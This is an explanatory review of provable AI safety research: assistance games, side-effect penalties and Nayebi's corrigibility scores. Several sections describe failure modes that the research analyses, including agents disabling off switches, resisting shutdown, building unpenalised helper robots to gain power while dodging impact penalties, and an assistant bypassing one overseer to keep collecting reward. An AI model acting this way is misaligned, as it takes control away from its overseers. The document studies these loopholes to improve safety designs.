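The two players might be able to learn a good pair of policies by practice. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient algorithms with a proof that this works. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward they earned.

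Part of the difficulty is choosing a code, meaning which action each button stands for. Suppose the human has two buttons and six possible wishes. Assistant action A satisfies wishes 1 to 4, B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. If the buttons mean B and C, they cover every wish. A planner who starts with A because it satisfies the most wishes can cover only five. With many buttons and wishes, this is a classic hard problem. Even guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, about 63 per cent, is computationally intractable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to assistance games. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

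Their algorithms reach that fraction, apart from a shortfall that grows in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, up to logarithms, and so becomes negligible per round. With ten actions for each player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the shortfall exceeds the largest possible total reward until about a hundred million rounds have passed. If the players agree on a codebook in advance, the shortfall grows only like √T, and the number of rounds drops to tens of thousands. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

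The assistant can use any good algorithm for learning in a changing environment, but the human has a harder job. In every round she feeds all her earlier preferences into an optimisation algorithm, which returns policies for both players, and then she follows hers. The algorithm rarely changes the policies, because the assistant has to catch up after each change. Nobody instructs an assistant this way. The assistant also needs to see the reward after each round, although the reward depends on a preference that only the human knows.

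The theorem also assumes that the human's preferences do not react to the game. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, any learners fall behind the best fixed pair by at least one sixth of a point per round. Real people are not adversaries, but an assistant could well change what its user wants, and the theorem does not cover that. It concerns only the total reward, so a single round could still be disastrous.

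### Building houses with real people

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *AssistanceZero*. They fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for a best pair of policies. The task was to help build a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a plan that only the human could see. There were more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than twenty.

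A standard learning algorithm failed, apparently because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next actions, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to build.

To choose a model of human behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight candidate models with the recordings. Two models that assumed nearly optimal behaviour predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished just 17 per cent in that time. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning and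 finished 44 per cent.

With this simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. When a participant removed one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the others. These results show that a human model built from a small amount of data can be good enough to be useful, though they are not a guarantee.

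It also supports the best defence of assistance games, which is that every method of learning from people assumes something about them, and assistance games make the assumption explicit. Training a chatbot on human ratings assumes that people give high ratings to what is good for them. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled, so the training can reward deceptive answers. The assumption about raters is usually implicit in the training method, so researchers have no separate human model to test or replace. In the Minecraft study the assumption was a program, so the researchers could reject the versions that did not behave like people.

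That is a real advantage, but the test worked because the researchers had given each participant a plan, so they knew the goal and could measure how people with that goal behave. When nobody knows the goal independently, a model of a person and its counterpart with the opposite reward make the same predictions, and no recording of behavior can show which is right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some human values cannot be weighed on a common scale, the utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The game allows for uncertainty about which function a person has, but not for the possibility that she has none.

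## Impact penalties and the choice of what to preserve

An assistance game needs a model of the human, and the model may be wrong. Impact penalties are meant to prevent harm without such a model. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room can easily reward it for getting the box there, but she can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. So she penalizes the robot for any change it makes to the world, and hopes that this covers the damage she didn't think of.

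Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is a weight. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but then a robot could never make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the robot breaks the eggs, because the task is worth a lot and there is no other way to do it. It walks round a vase, because walking through it would save only a few seconds.

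Somebody has to choose the formula's baseline, measure of deviation and weight. These choices determine what the agent preserves, even though the formula contains no list of fragile objects.

### Relative reachability

One simple measure of impact is how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state. This stops working as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, because the penalty is then at its maximum. A robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

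Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. In a world without chance, let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and let it be 0 if the agent can't get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Relative reachability has been tested in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of square cells. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's path. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Neither move lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back from the side, the agent is on the wrong side of the box. A penalty for losing the starting state therefore treats the two moves alike, and the agent takes the shortcut.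 Relative reachability makes the agent take the longer route, because it penalizes ruling out states, and a box in the corner rules out many more of them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. (Nayebi's corrigible agent has a penalty of this kind as one of its five scores.) Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives

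R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is the weight. Dividing by the second sum makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for putting flowers in the vase and one for standing at the window, with these values:

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Walk through the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase | 6 | 0 | 5 |
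| Standing at the window | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Walking through the vase changes the first value by 6 and the second by 1, so the penalty is λ × 7/10. Walking around it changes the first value by 1 and doesn't change the second, so the penalty is λ × 1/10. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalties differ by about 0.4, so the robot breaks the vase only if the shortcut is worth more than that.

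The robot is also penalized for getting closer to the window, although this harms nobody. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

### What has a proof and what has only experiments

None of the theorems about attainable utility shows that the agent will avoid damage in general. *Conservative Agency* proves that the agent's estimates for the penalised reward converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the agent explores and adjusts its estimates in the standard way. The agent therefore learns to optimise the penalised reward, whether or not that reward encourages safe behaviour.

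*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) contains a theorem that comes closer. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way. Then for any reward function on states with values between 0 and 1, the highest discounted totals it can achieve from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Since no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the difference is at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the maximum. For γ = 0.97 and k = 5, this is 14 per cent.

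The bound holds even for a reward function that nobody has managed to write down, including the one the designer wanted. It is therefore a real guarantee for an agent that can quickly undo whatever it does, but it gives no protection against breaking a vase, which the agent cannot undo.

The rest of the evidence comes from experiments. In five gridworlds built to provoke bad behaviour, the full version of attainable utility preservation avoided it every time. An ordinary learning agent caused damage or disabled its off switch in three of the five, and relative reachability failed in two. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference between the two methods to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and also counted gains.

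Gridworlds have a few dozen states. SafeLife, a test suite that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns that the reward ignores. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that both methods needed more research before they could work in worlds this large. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got attainable utility preservation to work there with a single auxiliary reward, and compared it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

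| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects in the second and third tasks but also less reward. In the fourth task, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty. All these agents worked in worlds they had trained in. The results show that a penalty can prevent much of the damage with little loss of reward, though a lot of damage can remain.

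### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline looks like a technicality, but each obvious candidate gives the agent a bad incentive.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so it takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

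If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent leaves the customer alone, because he eats the sushi in the baseline too. But suppose the agent is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of the belt. It breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized for the difference after saving the vase. Once the agent has collected its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

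Attainable utility preservation avoids that by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once, so it has no reason to reverse it. But this also removes its reason to undo effects that it should undo. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. By the next step, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

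Their remedy is to return to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and to write a task reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. The agent then closes the door and leaves the rescued vase alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that still collects reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. The continuing reward may also outweigh new side effects. They consider offsetting unsolved. The agent has to know which effects are the point of the task (an intact vase) and which are incidental (an open door), and neither baseline contains that information.

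A more basic problem arises when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a motorway does nothing, it will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that a car on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, since the car is about to be wrecked in the baseline where it does nothing.

Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline should represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, say that it need only represent what happens by default, because an agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes that would have occurred without it. The second view is consistent but gives a weaker guarantee, since a car can be no worse than one with nobody steering and still be unsafe. The first view requires the designer to supply a policy that is safe in every situation the car can get into. This is easier than designing a good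 driver, because the car need only slow down and pull over. But it is still a large part of the safety problem, and Lindner and colleagues list it as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

### Effects that arrive later

A penalty also depends on the agent's forecasts. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. If the agent disables its off switch now, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing now, the formula uses the total it could expect by pursuing the auxiliary reward from the next step on. It would then disable the switch at that step and expect 249. The difference is only 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch is very small, even though this is one of the most consequential things an agent can do.

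The agent can avoid this mistake by simulating and comparing two cases, one in which it acts once and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout. It shuts down in the second case, and the difference between the two is about 250. The version of attainable utility preservation that passed all five gridworlds made this comparison with a perfect model of its world and a nine-step forecast, while the version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

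Real agents have neither perfect models nor nine-step worlds, and the simulations cause problems of their own. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent planning to jump must assess the jump as if it could do nothing about the landing. They also describe a problem that gets worse as forecasts get better. In a chaotic world, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that can foresee this receives a large penalty for moving at all, unless its impact measure distinguishes a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane.

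The designer might respond by lowering the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. The experiments show the upper limit on λ. In the five gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so reaching the goal would have earned the agent 1 − λ, which is negative.

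### Which abilities count, and whose

The measure of deviation has to capture the changes people care about. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this, because the measure ranks the two reactions in the wrong order. The same penalty discourages the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product.

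Attainable utility preservation has this problem in its choice of auxiliary rewards. If we replace the reward for flowers in the vase example with one for reaching the door, which is worth 6 whatever the robot does, the penalty for walking through the vase becomes λ × 1/10. All of that penalty is for getting closer to the window, and none is for breaking the vase. A designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what she values, but then she is again writing down her values.

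Krakovna and colleagues make this choice openly in their 2020 paper on the future-task approach. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. So the agent receives a bonus for remaining able to do a second task, which it doesn't yet know. The second task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent would need n steps to reach the goal, and an imaginary agent that had done nothing so far would need n′, the bonus is proportional to γ^max(n, n′).

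A short proof then shows that the agent has no reason to interfere with others. Since max(n, n′) is never less than n′, the bonus is never more than γ^n′, which is what the agent gets by doing nothing. No policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing, so the agent's only reason to act is its task.

The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a visitor has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop him when he is going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself when he isn't. To do this, it has to know whether he will knock the vase over this time, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to give the agent that knowledge outside a simulation.

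In the gridworlds, an agent with an exact version of the bonus left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other tests. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the hardest test. There, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

Krakovna and colleagues say that their approach reduces the problem of defining side effects to the simpler problem of defining future tasks. It is simpler, and the reduction is useful, but treating all states as equally likely goals is a strong premise. A robot makes the same number of states unreachable by shredding a blank sheet of paper as by shredding somebody's will. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which tasks are likely, which leads back to the difficulties of learning from people. Turner (2022), in *On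 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recasts the avoidance of side effects as a game in which the human reveals the objective later. Until then, the agent does as well as it can on average over the plausible objectives, so somebody must decide which objectives are plausible.

All these penalties concern what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, see this as a defect, because an agent can preserve its own abilities at other people's expense. In one of their examples, a worker robot takes a tool from the shed and carries it around all day after using it, which keeps the tool available to the robot but to nobody else. Their method adds the expected future welfare of others to the agent's reward, and assumes that the agent already has a probability distribution over those others' value functions.

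Stuart Armstrong describes a more serious way to exploit the same feature in the *Appendix* to his 2020 posts on subagents. Suppose a robot under attainable utility preservation builds a second robot that has the same task and no penalty. The second robot helps or hinders the first to keep the first robot's auxiliary values where they would have been if the first had done nothing. The first robot incurs almost no penalty, while the second acquires power freely. Armstrong argues that in many circumstances an agent can build such a helper without triggering the penalty. The convergence proofs still hold, because they concern the penalised reward, which the first robot is optimising very well. Turner writes in his thesis that he offers a way to reduce an agent's impact, but no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

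### An ordering of actions, and a definition of catastrophe

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm using causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened otherwise. Under its definition, an action harms a person if her outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. The agent's reward is the outcome minus a weight times the proportion of people harmed, which has the same form as an impact penalty.

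In an example from Li and colleagues, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the time it is the worse option for the patient. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the rate of harm. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far their algorithm's policy, learned from finite data, can fall short of the best one. The bound depends on the error in the estimated harm and on the learning algorithm's error and starting point. Under a further condition, they also bound the rate of harm.

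The theorem assumes that the actions come already ordered, for instance from the most aggressive treatment to the mildest, and that the data record everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without surgery at the same time, so the data can't show how closely her two possible outcomes are correlated. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ, and the harm rate can depend heavily on it. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average, and outcomes under either treatment follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Their formula then gives a harm rate of 36 per cent if ρ is 0, and 13 per cent if ρ is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

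These premises are often reasonable in medicine, because doctors usually know which of two treatments is more aggressive, and a hospital can investigate what its records leave out. But a household robot has thousands of possible actions, and nobody has an ordering of them to supply.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer no guarantee, but they define something a guarantee could rule out. Breaking a vase makes the world worse than leaving the agent switched off, and yet it is no catastrophe. So they use two reference values. The baseline value V₀ is the expected value, by the designer's own preferences, of never deploying the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is that of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with anybody's preferences, such as a city in Minecraft turning into randomly placed blocks. An agent's performance V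 is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the paper's sample gridworld, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Because V is an average over possible outcomes, an agent that leaves the world at V₀ nine times in ten and reduces it to V⊥ otherwise counts as only 0.1-catastrophic. Proving that an agent stays above such a threshold still requires assumptions about what people prefer and what the agent will do.

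### Why random goals worked

The definition makes sense only if V₀ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. That long arrangement is also the best reason to expect an impact penalty to work without a model of the human. If the world is already mostly as people like it, an agent that leaves it alone will avoid violating many preferences it has no information about.

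The experiments support this more strongly than the theory gave reason to expect. In *Conservative Agency*, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of these rewards before one happened to resemble "don't break things". But five were enough in the gridworld with the box, and one was enough in SafeLife. Turner and his co-authors infer that breaking things makes most goals harder to reach, so almost any goal can stand in for the right one.

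If so, the premise about auxiliary goals assumes much less than it seems to, since the goals needn't resemble human values to protect them. But no theorem establishes when this holds, and it isn't well understood even in SafeLife, where four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could not explain why. Such protection is most plausible against damage that also hinders the agent. Flooding a kitchen would make many random goals harder for a robot to reach, but reading somebody's diary would affect hardly any of them.

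## Provable corrigibility with learned safety scores

An agent with little impact on the world may still lie to its overseers or act without asking them. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines attainable utility preservation with four other scores, weights the five so that safety counts for more than the task, and proves that an agent that maximises the weighted total is corrigible. He also gives theorems for agents that learned their scores from data, as a modern AI system would have to.

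The paper first appeared in July 2025, and the latest version came out in February 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference. In an earlier version, Nayebi wrote that the remaining challenge was "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". In the latest version, Nayebi leaves this sentence out and says that the results are not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs", but the three main theorems are the same.

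Nayebi uses several scores because of an impossibility result. Suppose an agent maximises a single reward, and one of its actions permanently replaces that reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise receive. The agent will take that action, and it will resist shutdown, which gives no reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five criteria of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this kind.

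But Nayebi's own agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which is also a single number, so it too would favour an action that replaced the sum with something much larger. The weights settle conflicts between safety and the task but don't stop the agent from overwriting the total, so the theorems must also assume that nothing can overwrite it. Nayebi suggests hard-coding the scores and penalising the agent for changing them.

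### Five scores and their weights

The setting adds messages to the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues. The assistant can still act without asking, wait for approval or switch itself off.

| Score | How the assistant earns it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| 2. Switch access | minus any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 |
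| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says follows from the facts and its observations, otherwise −1 | −1 or 1 |
| 4. Low impact | minus the average change in some auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 |
| 5. Task | ordinary usefulness | −B to B |

The assistant maximises the expected value of α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is smaller than the one before. Write c for the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

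α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

cα₄ > 2Bα₅

By Theorem 1, in a single round, every assistant that maximises this total waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact on the auxiliary rewards. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

The first score rewards the assistant for waiting, and the proof shows that nothing else can outweigh that reward. With B = 1, c = 1 and weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, an assistant that waits scores at least 5 − 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, even if it also lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An assistant that acts unasked scores at most −5 + 2 + 0.1 = −2.9, even if everything else goes perfectly. So waiting is better by at least 4.8. Two similar comparisons show that telling the truth beats lying and that having no impact beats having some.

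Nayebi's assistant waits no matter how many mistakes the human makes, unlike the robot in the original off-switch game. The proof of deference therefore no longer has to assume that the human is rational, which is an improvement.

Letting the assistant send messages also helps. In Garber and colleagues' example with two versions of an operating system, the best plan without messages was worth 7/4 and sometimes bypassed the human. Nayebi's assistant has to wait for the human, but it can tell her which code it has. If it does, she approves only the two good combinations, worth 3 and 5, and the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

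### What the definitions supply

Theorem 1 shows that the assistant will ask, but it assumes, as a rule of the game, that the assistant stops when the human says no. The criterion about helpers and successors also holds by definition, because Nayebi defines creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits all five scores. The proof also assumes that waiting never damages the switch, although a person might approve an action that does.

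These premises are about machinery, and some are easy to check. The assistant's own output shows whether it waited for approval. A developer can write a small program that blocks any action without a recorded approval, and engineers can inspect that program, so the first score doesn't have to be learned from data. But the program also makes Theorem 1 unnecessary for getting deference.

The fourth score is harder because the proof assumes that there is always a true message that leads to no impact. A proposed action might be useful but change one of the auxiliary rewards, while a refusal would change none. Because low impact outweighs the task, the assistant then has a reason to pick whichever true statements will make the person refuse.

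Another difficulty is that the penalty depends on expected changes, so a one per cent chance of completely changing an auxiliary reward may add only 0.01 to it. With the weights above, an assistant would accept that risk to improve its task score by 0.2, which counts for 0.02 after weighting. The third condition rules this out by assuming a smallest penalty c, but when probabilities can be arbitrarily small there may be no such c. Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, a one-in-a-million risk receives the same penalty as a one-in-ten risk. Almost every action carries some risk, so an assistant with this penalty would have a reason to avoid nearly everything useful.

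### When the scores are learned

Theorem 2 allows for errors. Let ε_model be the most by which the learned total can differ from the true one, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best policy. The margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅.

The probability that the assistant acts unasked, switches itself off, lies or has an impact is then at most

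(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

In the example, the margins are 4.8, 2.8 and 0.8, and the second factor is about 1.8. Even with a perfect planner, ε_model must be at most 0.0014 to keep the chance of failure below one per cent. The total can range over 18.2 points, so the learned scores must be accurate to about one part in thirteen thousand.

In the abstract, Nayebi says that each score is "learned to mean-squared error" ε. This limits the average error, but Theorems 2 and 3 limit the error on every possible history. The difference is especially large for truthfulness. If a yes-or-no lie detector misjudges a single possible message, the third score is off by 2 there, and the total is off by 4. A uniform error bound of 0.0014 therefore requires a detector that never makes a mistake, which assumes that lie detection is already solved.

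The premise about planning is also stronger than it seems, because Theorem 2 measures ε_ctrl by the true scores. An assistant that is nearly optimal by the true scores seldom misbehaves, however bad its learned scores are, so ε_model is redundant. But a developer can only observe how well the assistant does on the learned scores. If ε_ctrl is measured by the learned scores, the same argument gives ε_ctrl + 2ε_model in place of ε_ctrl + 4ε_model, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate those scores are.

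The proof uses the uniform bound only to compare averages under two policies, the assistant's own and a corrected version of it, so a weaker premise would be enough: that the average error is small under both. If the other scores are perfect and the factor of 4 stays, the lie detector could make at most about one mistake in 2,900 messages. This is demanding but not absurd. But the limit applies to the messages the assistant sends after training against the detector. If that training makes some histories up to 10,000 times more likely than they were in the detector's own data, the root mean squared error on that data has to be a hundred times smaller than the tolerated average, or about 0.000014.

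### Many rounds and the discount factor

Over many rounds, a safe choice now might cost the assistant something later. Theorem 3 allows for the worst case, in which everything goes badly after a safe choice and well after an unsafe one. A single round's total is never larger in size than

B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅,

so the later loss is at most 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The theorem requires all three margins to exceed this amount.

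In an appendix to the earlier version, Nayebi says that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 in the best case, c = 1. For larger γ, he proposes reward clipping, which cuts off rewards at some limit. He gets 1/3 by increasing α₄, but α₄ has to stay below three other weights, and all of them count towards B_max. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, takes this into account. Let c = 1, and let m be the smallest of the three margins.

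- Since Δ₃ is at least m, α₄ is at least m.
- Since Δ₂ is at least m, 2α₃ is at least m + α₄, so α₃ is at least m.
- Since α₂ is larger than α₃, it is larger than m.
- Since Δ₁ is at least m, 2α₁ is at least m + 2α₃ + α₄, so α₁ is at least 2m.

Together these make B_max larger than 5m. The theorem needs m > 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), so γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/10, and γ less than 1/11. Weights close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a negligible weight on the task, allow γ to be arbitrarily close to 1/11.

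An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 gives a reward in the next round less than a tenth of the weight it gives one now, whereas designers often choose 0.99. When c is smaller, the limit is c/(9 + 2c). If the fourth score averages two yes-or-no auxiliary rewards, changing one of them incurs a penalty of 1/2, so c is 1/2 and the limit falls to 1/20. If the designer rounds penalties up in steps of 0.1, c is 0.1 and the limit is 1/92. The earlier version suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but multiplying every weight by ten multiplies both sides of the condition by ten, so the limit stays the same.

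Clipping doesn't help enough either. If the designer clips each round's total to between −L and L, no choice can change that total by more than 2L. The margin is therefore at most 2L, while the possible later loss is 2Lγ/(1 − γ), so the condition fails for every γ of 1/2 or more.

Even where the condition holds, the bound on failure weakens quickly. For T rounds it is

ε_γ × [sum of 1/(Δ − 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ)) over the three margins] × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

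where ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.05 and the best-case weights, the first bracket is about 6.3, and the bound works out as follows.

| Rounds | Multiplier on the error | Error allowed for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 133 | 0.000075 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.0000038 |
| 5 | 1,070,000 | 0.0000000094 |

With these weights, no discount factor brings the multiplier for five rounds below half a million. The last column gives a limit on the whole error term, so the learned scores would have to be even more accurate.

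Most of this growth comes from how the theorem measures planning error. A mistake in the fifth round hardly affects a total that multiplies that round's score by 0.05⁴, so a policy can be nearly optimal when measured from the first round and still behave terribly in the last. If the assistant is instead nearly optimal from every round onwards, according to its learned scores, the powers of 1/γ disappear and the multiplier for five rounds is about 32. A better theorem therefore seems possible, but it would need a stronger assumption about planning.

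Theorem 3 also bounds the loss of control, using a meter between 0 and 1 that rises when the assistant takes risks. As long as the assistant doesn't fail in any of the ways above, the probability that the meter passes λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For five rounds and λ = 1/2, the bound is 0.975, which rules out very little.

### Does discounting matter to one-step tests?

A defender of the design can object that this arithmetic is irrelevant because each of the four safety scores tests only a single step. Waiting earns the full deference score for the current step whatever happens later, and only the task score involves long-term plans. On this view, the discount factor should not weaken safety.

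This is a good objection, and it suggests a much better condition than the one in Theorem 3. Suppose the safe choice always earns the full safety scores, both now and in every later round. An unsafe choice then loses at least cα₄ now, and can gain at most 2Bα₅ in task reward in this round and each later one. The assistant stays safe if

cα₄ > 2Bα₅/(1 − γ).

With c = 1, B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the fourth weight must be more than 200 times the fifth. A designer can choose such weights.

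But the scores as defined don't meet this assumption. The first score is +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off, and 0 otherwise. An assistant that a human has switched off makes no moves, so it gets 0 in every later round instead of the 1 it would get by waiting. It therefore loses α₁ per round by being switched off.

Suppose the current overseer will switch the assistant off if it asks for approval now, while her replacement, who starts in the next round, will approve everything. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, an assistant that acts once without asking loses at most 6 in reward and gains 2 in each later round. Over a long future, these gains total 2γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 6 whenever γ is above 3/4 and reaches 198 at γ = 0.99. The assistant therefore bypasses the first overseer so that it can keep collecting reward for deferring to the second.

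A simple repair is to keep awarding the full safety scores after a human switches the assistant off. The objection then succeeds, provided that a safe option always exists and nothing can overwrite the scores. So the limit of 1/11 is a defect of this theorem and these definitions, and doesn't show that separate scores are a bad idea. The remaining difficulty is whether the learned scores are accurate.

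### How well learned scores hold up

Nayebi proposed a signal for each score. For example, he suggested checking statements against retrieved documents to score truthfulness, and using an ordinary reward model trained on human or AI ratings to score the task. He thought the signals for truthfulness and impact worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents that use tools for hours would need richer data.

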